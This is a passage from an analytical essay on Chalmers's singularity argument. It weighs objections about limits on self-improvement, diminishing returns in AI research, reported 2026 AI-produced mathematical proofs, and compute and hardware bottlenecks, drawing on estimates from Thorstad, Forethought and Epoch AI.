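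Chalmers finds it implausible that human builders could create AI at exactly their own level but no higher. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher in the symposium, offered a possible reason for such a limit. He argued that people would need complete knowledge of themselves and a complete psychology of thinking to design something more intelligent than a human. Chalmers answers that people could emulate a brain by brute force and work out the theory later by experimenting on the emulation. Learning and artificial evolution might also produce intelligence that works quite differently from ours, so builders might not need to understand themselves at all.

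A teacher at a talk Chalmers gave in Berkeley suggested an example of how a takeoff might fail. Good's argument seems to apply to teaching too: if we trained a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, she could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers thinks it is far from clear that we could train the first superteacher, because no simple extension of ordinary teacher training seems likely to produce one. If we can't, the explosion never starts, even though nobody is preventing it. AI might be different, because engineers can redesign the machine, while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have. But the example shows that being able to train teachers does not guarantee being able to train teachers better than ourselves.

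### Arguments from the theory of computation

Selmer Bringsjord, whose view that humans are more powerful than any Turing machine came up under premise 1, also argued that AI could never reach superintelligence. In Chalmers's account of the argument, M2 systems have the power of a Turing machine and include every ordinary computer. M3 systems can do things no Turing machine can, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop running. Bringsjord held that M2 systems can never create M3 systems, so ordinary AI can never lead to AI++ and one of the three premises must be false.

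Chalmers makes four replies. Two of them came up under premise 1: Bringsjord gives no good reason to put humans in M3, and if humans are there, engineers might use the same natural processes to build AI in M3. The other two concern what M2 machines could be or do:

- *Intelligence is not the same thing as computational class.* If humans are in M2, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all in it. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top, so there may be room in M2 for AI+ and AI++.
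- *The theorem covers only a narrow kind of creation.* It applies to a machine that uses nothing but its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, an M2 machine that can observe and manipulate them might use them to assemble an M3 machine, much as a person who can't lift ten tonnes can build a crane.

Even if M2 machines can never create M3 machines, AI must stop at human level only if anything more intelligent than a human has to be in M3. Bringsjord has not shown this.

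Wiedermann (2012), in *A computability argument against superintelligence*, models thinking systems as evolving, interactive machines that are more powerful than Turing machines. He finds an infinite hierarchy of them, some above the human level. Because the hierarchy extends above humans, an objection based on it would have to be that we can't reach the higher levels.

McDermott (2012) objected that no method is extendible without limit. His more precise version, *Theorem (informal statement)*, is that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. If P = NP, computers could quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, and most computer scientists believe that they can't. But McDermott's version of an extendible method must produce programs that quickly solve larger and larger cases of notoriously hard problems. People can't do that either, so a machine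 could be more intelligent than any person without being able to do it.

In his own reply, Chalmers says that "small finite extendibility is enough". The method has to get from AI to AI+, and it doesn't matter if it then fails. He does not expect any single method to lead all the way to AI++, because he thinks more intelligent systems will keep inventing new ones. (McDermott's other complaint, that the gains might shrink, concerns premise 3.)

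McDermott's doubts about particular methods are a bigger threat. According to Awret, he argued against all three methods that Chalmers considers extendible: direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution. Chalmers's argument needs only a small extension, but at least one method has to allow it.

### The mathematics results of 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs of several results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If the proofs are correct, they are the best evidence so far on whether machines can reason better than people.

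The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that the motion can break down, including a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), an unreleased model needed 88 hours and 10,000 agents (programs that work on a task with little supervision).

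The proof depends on an outside force pushing the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, allows this. Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled", as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports, but it won't consider any solution until the work has been in print for two years and has won general acceptance. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code and the written paper do not match. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution anyway.

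Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but "not without controversy". Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned whether OpenAI had used unpublished work that he and a colleague, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had stored in an OpenAI product. OpenAI denied it, Hindustan Times reports. Buckmaster and Alpöge then released their own AI-assisted paper, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside force. By late November nobody could fully check it, because they had not released a data file that one key step requires.

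On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results. So that experts could start on them, it released its model's work on two: the Kakeya conjecture about rotating a thin needle, and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It withheld the third, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said they were satisfied on 10 November. They had checked that the Lean code stated the right problem, but did not claim to understand the whole 1,147-page proof. The other half of that problem, the "mass gap", remains open.

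Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's model Claude, has been checked most directly. The organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library examined the 17 million lines of code, which no person had read in full, and certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November, Hindustan Times reports.

A critic who thinks people are at the upper limit has to explain how machines solved problems that the best mathematicians could not, and she could say that the machines did more work. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Enough mathematicians of ordinary human ability might have done the same. The physicist Edward Witten made a similar point about the Yang–Mills proof, which builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. "If there had been ten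 Balabans," he told Mint, "this would have been done by the 1990s." Chalmers himself holds that speed is not intelligence, so a result that came only from more work would be little evidence of where the limit lies.

The Riemann proof is harder to explain this way. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me". Claude supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. Still, he expects someone to find a simpler route that makes most of the argument unnecessary, so people might have been able to find a proof themselves.

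People have built systems that find proofs no person had found, so it can't be a general rule that a system never surpasses its builders at any task. Pocket calculators had already surpassed people at arithmetic, but proving theorems is much closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

### Why this is not yet AI+

AI+ must be more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and on any measure that fits our intuitive judgments, surpassing everyone at one thing is not enough. How much we can infer about other abilities from mathematical results depends on whether abilities grow together, which we can't determine from those results alone.

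Mathematics is also unusually well suited to these systems, because a model can produce thousands of flawed arguments and Lean will reject every one that contains a false step. Medicine and materials science have no comparable check, as Hindustan Times points out, so it is harder to pick out one good answer from thousands of bad ones. An AI+ would have to do better than the most intelligent human in those fields too.

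People also still contributed to some of the results, as Alpöge did by choosing the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. But Chalmers counts a person as an artificial system if technology forms part of how they think, so this matters less than it seems to. He was thinking of brain implants and of "extended minds", his and Andy Clark's term for minds that include tools outside the head. Perhaps a mathematician and Claude together are such a system. But Alpöge does not fully understand Claude's part of the proof, so it is odd to call it part of his mind, and the pair would still have to surpass the most intelligent human at more than mathematics.

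The absence of AI+ in 2026 is not evidence of a ceiling, because Premise 2 allows decades for AI+ to follow AI, and people still disagree about whether AI has arrived.

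## The objection from diminishing returns

Premise 3 of the singularity argument states that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+, absent defeaters. People who doubt this often expect each round of improvement to bring less than the last. Many improvements might then add up to very little, or to a great deal only after thousands of years.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues for premise 3 by induction along a chain of machines. The chain starts with AI₁, the first AI+, and each later machine must exceed its creator by at least δ, the margin by which AI₁ exceeded its creator, AI₀. Chalmers treats δ as a ratio and superintelligence (AI++) as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, which blocks the objection that any number of increases of δ might still fall short.

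The inductive step from each machine in the chain to the next depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI₁ is the best machine AI₀ could design and is 10% more intelligent than AI₀. If the thesis is true, AI₁ can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself, but if it is false, AI₁ may be unable to design a more intelligent machine and the chain would end.

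Chalmers calls the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument, though he needs it to hold only for some class of systems that we can get started on, for one particular value of δ, and for a limited number of generations. Two years later, he wrote that the success of his argument might depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

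The "teaching explosion" proposed by a teacher in Berkeley depends on a proportionality thesis for teaching. Chalmers thinks this thesis arguably fails even for ordinary teachers. If one teacher is 10% better than another, her pupils won't necessarily become teachers who are 10% better than the other's pupils. He also thinks the limits of the pupils' brains may shrink the gains further.

Shrinking gains are not a defeater. Suppose AI₁ is eager to build a successor, has all the money and peace it needs, and after years of work produces a machine 5% better than itself. Nothing stopped AI₁ from using its capacity to build better machines, but that capacity was too small to produce a larger gain. If each later machine improves on its predecessor by even less, there could be AI+ and no defeaters but never AI++, which premise 3 rules out.

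Diminishing returns can, however, lead to a defeater. If the next small improvement costs a trillion dollars, the owners of the machines may decide that it isn't worth the money. Their decision is a motivational defeater if the machines would have reached AI++ within decades with the funding. If the machines would not have reached it even with the funding, premise 3 is false whatever the owners decide.

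### Three series

The gains in Chalmers's example shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Compounded, they approach a limit of about 1.21 times the starting level, which no machine in the series exceeds.

McDermott raised this objection in the 2012 symposium, arguing that the singularity argument is unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, will reach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already exclude such a series, since each machine in the chain must exceed its creator by at least δ. Chalmers is right about the definitions, but McDermott could restate the point as an attack on the inductive step. If AI₁ is 10% better than its creator but can build only a machine 5% better than itself, that machine is not an AI₂. The inductive step then fails because no AI₂ follows AI₁. Chalmers accepts that a critic can question this step, but says that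 McDermott's formal point gives no reason to do so.

With a constant gain of 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Today's largest models need several months of continuous training. If each generation took three months, the whole process would take about 12 years, which is well within a timescale of decades.

Gains can also shrink without the total reaching a ceiling. Suppose the first generation brings a gain of 10%, the second 5%, the third 3.3%, and the nth 10%/n. If these gains compound, the total grows without limit, but it takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to pass 100 times the starting level. At one generation per second, that would be roughly two trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe.

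A critic can therefore argue either that the gains converge somewhere below AI++, so that it never arrives, or that AI++ will arrive eventually but not "soon after" AI+. Either would make premise 3 false. Chalmers supports the timing with a separate claim, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than ours and so will take each step more quickly than we took the step to AI+. Faster hardware would help if the gains shrank a little, but no plausible speed makes up for 10¹⁹ generations.

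Percentages like these also depend on how we measure intelligence. Suppose each machine scores twice as high as its creator on some test, so the scores run 1, 2, 4, 8. If we counted doublings instead, the same machines could score 1, 2, 3, 4. Every gain is 100% on the first scale, while the gains on the second are 100%, 50% and 33%. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, for which it fails. He restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgments well enough, but those judgments are too vague to distinguish a 10% gain from a 5% gain.

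### Ideas that get harder to find

Records of past research show directly whether progress takes more work as a field matures. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, draws on economists' studies of several fields:

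- *Drugs.* For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- *Crops.* Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
- *Computer chips.* Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the industry kept this up only by spending vastly more, because the productivity of its research fell eighteenfold.

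Thorstad allows that machines would cope better than people with one cause of falling productivity, the difficulty of keeping up with a growing body of knowledge. But he thinks the main cause is that the remaining problems get harder, because any researcher, human or machine, will make the easy discoveries early. Even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

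He adds that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the things engineers improve. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

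The evidence from games is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used to measure skill. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. This objection doesn't apply to all the other examples, and Thorstad can fairly ask anyone who prefers a different measure to name it.

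Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than premise 3. He uses "the singularity hypothesis" to mean that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. He calculates that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for what most writers call an intelligence explosion. But twenty years is well within the decades that Chalmers allows. Someone could agree with Thorstad that growth won't accelerate and still accept premise 3 if they expected steady growth to last.

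### Turing and the next hill

Chalmers expected this objection, and he considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles. His main reply is that a 10% gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many kinds of breakthroughs, and so to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. As evidence, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing helped create the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

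Thorstad objects that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns will hold up later. Thorstad also argues that intelligence is different from the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't do what he did. It isn't obvious that the gap in design ability was small, because what Turing designed is good evidence that it was large. Finally, the proportionality thesis concerns machines that can design better machines, and it isn't obvious that Turing's computers could design anything.

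These criticisms seem right insofar as the example is meant to prove the thesis. Chalmers can avoid the confusion about intelligence by using the version of his argument that starts from a self-amplifying ability, such as programming. He would then need evidence that better programmers write programs that are better at programming by at least the same proportion, for many generations in a row.

His other reply is that a more intelligent system need not keep refining the method that produced it, since it could invent new methods or use "hill-leaping", jumping directly to a very different design. In Thorstad's analogy, the fisherman can move to another pond. This is a good answer to someone who has shown only that one method has diminishing returns, but a weaker one to a critic who thinks that new methods also get harder to find.

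There is some evidence for leaps in AI itself. An experiment led by Hans Gundlach, described in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, examined why language models now need far less computing power to reach a given level of performance. It compared an older neural network design, the LSTM, with a modern version of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Extrapolating to the size of recent models gives a factor of more than 20,000. Most of the gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

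So a couple of leaps may have done more than many small refinements. But the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, which the newsletter calls heroic. The advantage also grew because companies kept making their training runs bigger, which they can't do if computing power is fixed.

As a fallback, Chalmers argues that speed and numbers could have much of the same effect as greater intelligence, even if machines were close to the highest level possible. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He suggests that such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, if not quite as far as we are beyond a mouse. But he stipulates that running faster does not make a system more intelligent. If machines gain only speed and numbers, premise 3 is false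 as he wrote it, although the world might change almost as much.

### When the feedback loop speeds up

Research productivity can fall without slowing progress if the amount of research rises fast enough. If better machines do the research, each improvement supplies more researchers for the next one. Progress slows if the difficulty of the work grows faster than the supply of researchers.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this with a simplified example. A fixed amount of hardware runs one AI system, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware runs two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next two take 6 and 18 papers. The first three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling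 instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the number of AI systems grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into 8 months.

Economists describe the same loop with a growth equation:

growth rate of S = E^λ × S^(−β)

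S is the level of the software and E is the research effort. The exponent λ is less than 1 if researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. The ratio r = λ/β, which Forethought calls the returns to software research, is the number of times the software doubles when total research effort doubles once.

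When AI systems do all the research, E is proportional to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table gives the time for ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, as a multiple of the time for the first.

| r | Ten doublings if λ = 1 | Ten doublings if λ = 0.3 |
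|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 24.6 | 12.8 |
| 0.5 | 1,023 | 30.3 |

If the first doubling took a month and λ were 1, ten doublings would take about six months with r at 1.2 and about two years with r at 0.8. Progress slows in the second case, but both fit easily within Chalmers's timeframe. With r at 0.5, ten doublings would take 85 years, which is a very loose reading of "within decades". A critic who denies only the timing therefore needs r to be well below 1 or AI++ to be many more than ten doublings away.

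The lower value of λ is more realistic, and it narrows the differences because adding researchers then changes the pace less. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a median of 0.3. It assumes an exponent of 0.6 because researchers get in each other's way, then halves it because research also depends on computing power for experiments, which the model holds constant.

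Moore's law shows how productivity can fall even when r is high. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Productivity fell eighteenfold, so the industry had to increase its effort about eighteenfold to keep up that rate. That is a little over four doublings of effort, which makes r about 5. Earlier work by Tom Davidson, which Forethought cites, put r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for AI chips. This did not lead to an explosion because chips did not design their successors. In agriculture, by contrast, a 60% rise in spending was not enough to keep yields growing at the same rate. Thorstad's examples show that ideas get harder to find in both fields, but the objection requires AI software to behave more like agriculture than like chips.

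### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before machines take over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. The best data come from computer vision, in which programs learn to recognise images. Epoch measured the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a program to a given standard, and used the number of people in the field as a measure of effort. Forethought reports Epoch's central estimate of r as 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard technique for planning problems), 1.6 for programs that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

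None of these figures describes a world in which AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers. Forethought therefore adjusts the figure for computer vision step by step:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting point, computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training add further gains | 4 |
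| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy ideas that each larger scale of hardware opens up | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments multiply the estimate by almost 3, and the downward ones divide it by more than 3. Several of these adjustments are guesses. The first, for example, is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without the adjustment for techniques applied after training, the final estimate would be below 1. Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the estimate and a probability of about 60% that progress would speed up, at least at first.

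According to the Epoch AI newsletter post, which gives its writer's personal view, these estimates need two larger corrections, which point in opposite directions. Some published estimates assume that software becomes three times as efficient each year. The writer's best guess is now ten times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Three times is 1.6 doublings a year and ten times is 3.3, so this change alone would roughly double r.

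The other correction is to the estimates' assumption that researchers produced the gains, with some help from computing power for experiments. If much of the gain came from using a few good designs in ever larger training runs, as in the comparison with LSTMs, researchers contributed less than the estimates assume and r is lower. Some of the improvement also came from better training data, which might not depend on scale to the same degree. The newsletter's writer leans against a software intelligence explosion but puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within one year at about 15%.

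The estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 because their uncertainties are much larger than the distance between 1 and the central figures. This leaves the accelerating version of the argument in doubt. It weakens premise 3 less, because that premise could be true even if r is somewhat below 1.

### The pace today

If the METR researchers were right that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly thanks to its own models, then AI already speeds up AI research. That supports the idea of a feedback loop, but we can learn little about r from one speed-up, because a company could double its pace once and then find that each better model helped less than the last. To learn whether r was above or below 1, the company would have to compare successive speed-ups with the model improvements that caused them, and account for the work that people were still doing.

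Forethought treats the size of the initial jump as a separate question. It imagines replacing each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, giving 900 times as much research labour. Five AI researchers it cites expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average estimate of 5. Forethought's own equation gives a speedup of 15 for software alone, combining a factor of 2.8 from the extra researchers and 5.5 from their extra speed. Its final estimate for software is 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

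Using nine hundred times the labour to get eight times the progress is already a steeply diminishing return. λ measures this limit on adding researchers all at once. But r also depends on β, so progress could still accelerate after a modest jump.

### The distance to AI++

An equation in which r stays above 1 implies infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible. Thorstad cites a 1960 model of world population that had the same flaw. Growth had been accelerating, and the model implied an infinite population by 2026. Growth then slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

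Forethought allows for this by making r fall steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the best physically possible software. On its median assumptions, progress speeds up at first and starts to slow once software is a few orders of magnitude more efficient. Every series of improvements then converges, as McDermott said, so the argument depends on whether the limit is above or below AI++.

Forethought estimates the limit by comparing AI training with human learning. It guesses that the first systems able to automate AI research will learn between a hundred and a million times less efficiently than a person. It then adds between four and ten orders of magnitude because human education falls short of the ideal. For instance, people live too briefly to learn as much as their brains could hold, and they spend much of their time on things unrelated to their work. The total is between 6 and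 16 orders of magnitude, or 20 to 53 doublings, which Forethought calls a massive uncertainty.

To gauge how much intelligence those doublings would add, Forethought cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the effect of a million-fold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. The increase could mean a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and also more capable. Forethought puts the gap between each of them and the best human expert at about three times the gap between the best expert and a typical one. These researchers would be AI+ by any standard, and an enormous workforce, but the gap between them and humans looks much smaller than the gap between humans and mice.

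A million-fold increase is 20 doublings, and AI++ may need more. If r stayed at 0.8, λ were 1 and the first doubling took one month, 20 doublings would take almost 14 years and 40 would take about 450 years. So even if a critic is right that progress will keep slowing, premise 3 could still be true if AI++ is only 20 doublings away. At this rate of slowing, it would be false if AI++ is 40 doublings away.

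## The objection from hardware limits

AI systems run on chips, and chips need factories, electricity and money. Someone could accept everything Chalmers claims about intelligence and still expect the process to run out of hardware long before AI++. Chalmers was unsure how to classify this objection. In the footnote defining capacity in his 2010 paper, he describes a "blurry line" between bad circumstances that keep people from using a capacity and those that mean they never had it. He writes that resource limitations might fall on either side, but that "this will not matter much for our purposes".

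Chalmers's 2010 paper and his 2012 reply both class resource limitations, along with disasters, as situational defeaters. He notes that most feedback loops in nature slow down or stop because energy or some other resource runs short, and he accepts that the same might happen to AI. But he thinks foreseeable energy supplies will be enough for many generations of AI+, and that AI+ systems will probably find new ways to exploit energy. He expects much the same of money and other social resources.

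### Whether the classification matters

In one respect Chalmers is right that it matters little whether hardware limits count as a defeater or as grounds for denying a premise. If the hardware runs out, there will be no superintelligence, and anyone who only wants to know what will happen has to estimate that risk either way.

Whether a hardware limit is a defeater or a reason to deny a premise affects what would happen next. Suppose an AI+ system doesn't build its successor because there isn't enough electricity. If it has the capacity and lacks only the electricity, new power stations would restart the process. If the successor would need more electricity than anyone could ever generate, the process could not resume.

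Classifying resource limits as defeaters or as missing capacities also affects how much the conclusion claims. Nobody has ever had unlimited energy, matter or time, so if every resource limit were a defeater, "absent defeaters there will be AI++" would describe only an imaginary world with inexhaustible supplies. That is close to the near-trivial conclusion Chalmers wanted to avoid. If every limit instead counted as a missing capacity, a laboratory that had to wait six months for chips after a factory fire would be unable to build AI, in the sense that matters to the argument. Neither rule is acceptable, so some limits must count as defeaters and others as missing capacities.

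One objection discussed in the 2012 reply fits both labels, defeater and structural obstacle. Heylighen had suggested that machines without values would improve more and more slowly, converging on a limit. Chalmers treats the lack of values as a resource limitation and answers that an AI living in a rich environment would not have this problem. But he elsewhere calls improvements that converge on a limit "diminishing returns", which are a structural obstacle and not a defeater.

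"Hardware limits" can refer to at least four things, which need separate treatment. The laws of physics may restrict what any computer can do. Suppliers may fail to provide enough chips or power. Research may need experiments that extra thinking can't replace. Some of the work may be impossible to divide among many researchers.

### What physics allows

At the beginning of the 2010 paper, Chalmers concedes that the laws of physics would stop speed and intelligence from doubling forever. He thinks both might still reach the limits physics allows, and that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near those limits.

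Thorstad describes how close computer chips have come to their physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. Making them smaller is increasingly difficult, and at that scale quantum effects begin to interfere. Packing more of them into the same area also puts more energy through it, which eventually overheats the chip. He reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it has already ended.

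More money or motivation can't change physical limits such as the size of atoms, so if those limits ruled out AI++, premise 3 would be false. A critic would have to show much more than the end of Moore's law, because a company that can't fit more transistors on each chip can still buy more chips.

Physical limits do not threaten premise 1, because the human brain already exists and runs on about 20 watts. There is no similar proof that AI++ is possible. A critic could also attack the words "soon after" in premise 3, which Chalmers supports by claiming that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. That claim would hold even if chips stopped getting faster, because transistors already switch millions of times faster than neurons fire.

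### Too few chips, too little power

In 2010 Chalmers thought that software, rather than hardware, was the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress in algorithms has historically depended on ever more compute, the computing power that companies use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. They warn that a shortage of electricity or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, may limit the supply of compute.

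Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI companies are spending more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. They also note that better hardware usually takes years to arrive because somebody has to manufacture it and build the facilities. Thorstad makes a similar point about mining, chip factories and power generation. He thinks people may well speed up some of these processes, but not all of them, and not by thousands of times overnight.

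A shortage of this kind is usually at most a defeater, because the engineers know what to build and would build it if they had the electricity. Often it isn't even that, because premise 3 allows decades and a power station takes years to build. Thorstad's observation is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence within weeks of AI+, but Chalmers's argument doesn't require it to arrive that quickly.

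A chip shortage would do more damage if AI progress depended heavily on new hardware. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or training compute. They estimate, roughly, that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, would have to make AI researchers at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9% per point since companies launched coding agents, though it has been rising. If they are right, improvements in AI don't yet sustain an acceleration by themselves, and a long halt in the supply of chips would be serious.

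Some models give hardware a smaller role. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the total labour of AI researchers as compute multiplied by the efficiency of their software:

L = C × A

Software then improves at a rate proportional to C^λ × A^(1+λ−β), where λ and β have the same meanings as in the growth equation for diminishing returns. Doubling the compute multiplies the rate by 2^λ, an increase of 23% if λ is 0.3, but does not change the exponent on A. That exponent determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, so in this model having too few chips delays AI++ but does not affect whether progress accelerates.

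That is only true if compute is used only to run the AI researchers. Companies also use it for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves a full account of compute's roles to future research.

### When thinking can't replace experiments

AI research is largely experimental. A researcher has an idea for a better training method, trains a model with it, and checks whether the model improves. A million brilliant researchers sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting for results.

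Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that he describes as rough. He calls it one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates through better software alone. Economists express it with a formula for production from two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

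Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and α is the weight given to compute. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 0 or more, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, the two are complements, and increasing only one of them can raise Y only up to a limit.

Suppose that compute (K), thinking (L) and the rate of progress (Y) all equal 1 today, that both inputs have a weight of 0.5, and that ρ is −0.2. L^(−0.2) then falls to about 0.25 with a thousand times as much thinking and about 0.06 with a million times as much. As L grows without limit, this term approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32. Without more compute, no number of researchers, however clever or fast, could make progress more than 32 times as fast as it is today.

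| Research labour compared with today | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The value −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing that Epoch AI had used to argue that a software explosion would end early. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which he translates into ceilings between about 2 and 100.

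The weights also affect the ceiling, although Davidson treats them as less important. The ceiling is α^(1/ρ), so with ρ at −0.2 it would be about 6 if compute had a weight of 0.7 and about 410 if the weight were 0.3. An example from Thorstad amounts to a special case of the same formula. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. That is the ceiling when ρ is −1 and the part that can't improve has a weight of 0.1.

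Davidson's replies in the Forethought note are mostly reasons to think that ρ is closer to 0 in AI research than in factories:

- *The estimates cover a narrow range.* In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. A software explosion would increase it by many orders of magnitude.
- *People adapt.* Estimates over longer periods find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Chad Jones suggests that this is because people eventually invent methods that make better use of whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might do so within days or weeks.
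- *Factories don't get smarter workers.* The estimates measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. Eight AI researchers guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.
- *Experiments get cheaper.* When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

A sceptic can answer the last of these by saying that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that those runs keep growing. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size over the past ten years, yet progress did not slow. This is a good reply, but it is about the whole world's capacity. A leading company that bought a growing share of the world's chips might have kept its own number of large experiments steady.

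He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so limits on compute would have little effect on the early stages of an explosion but might stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

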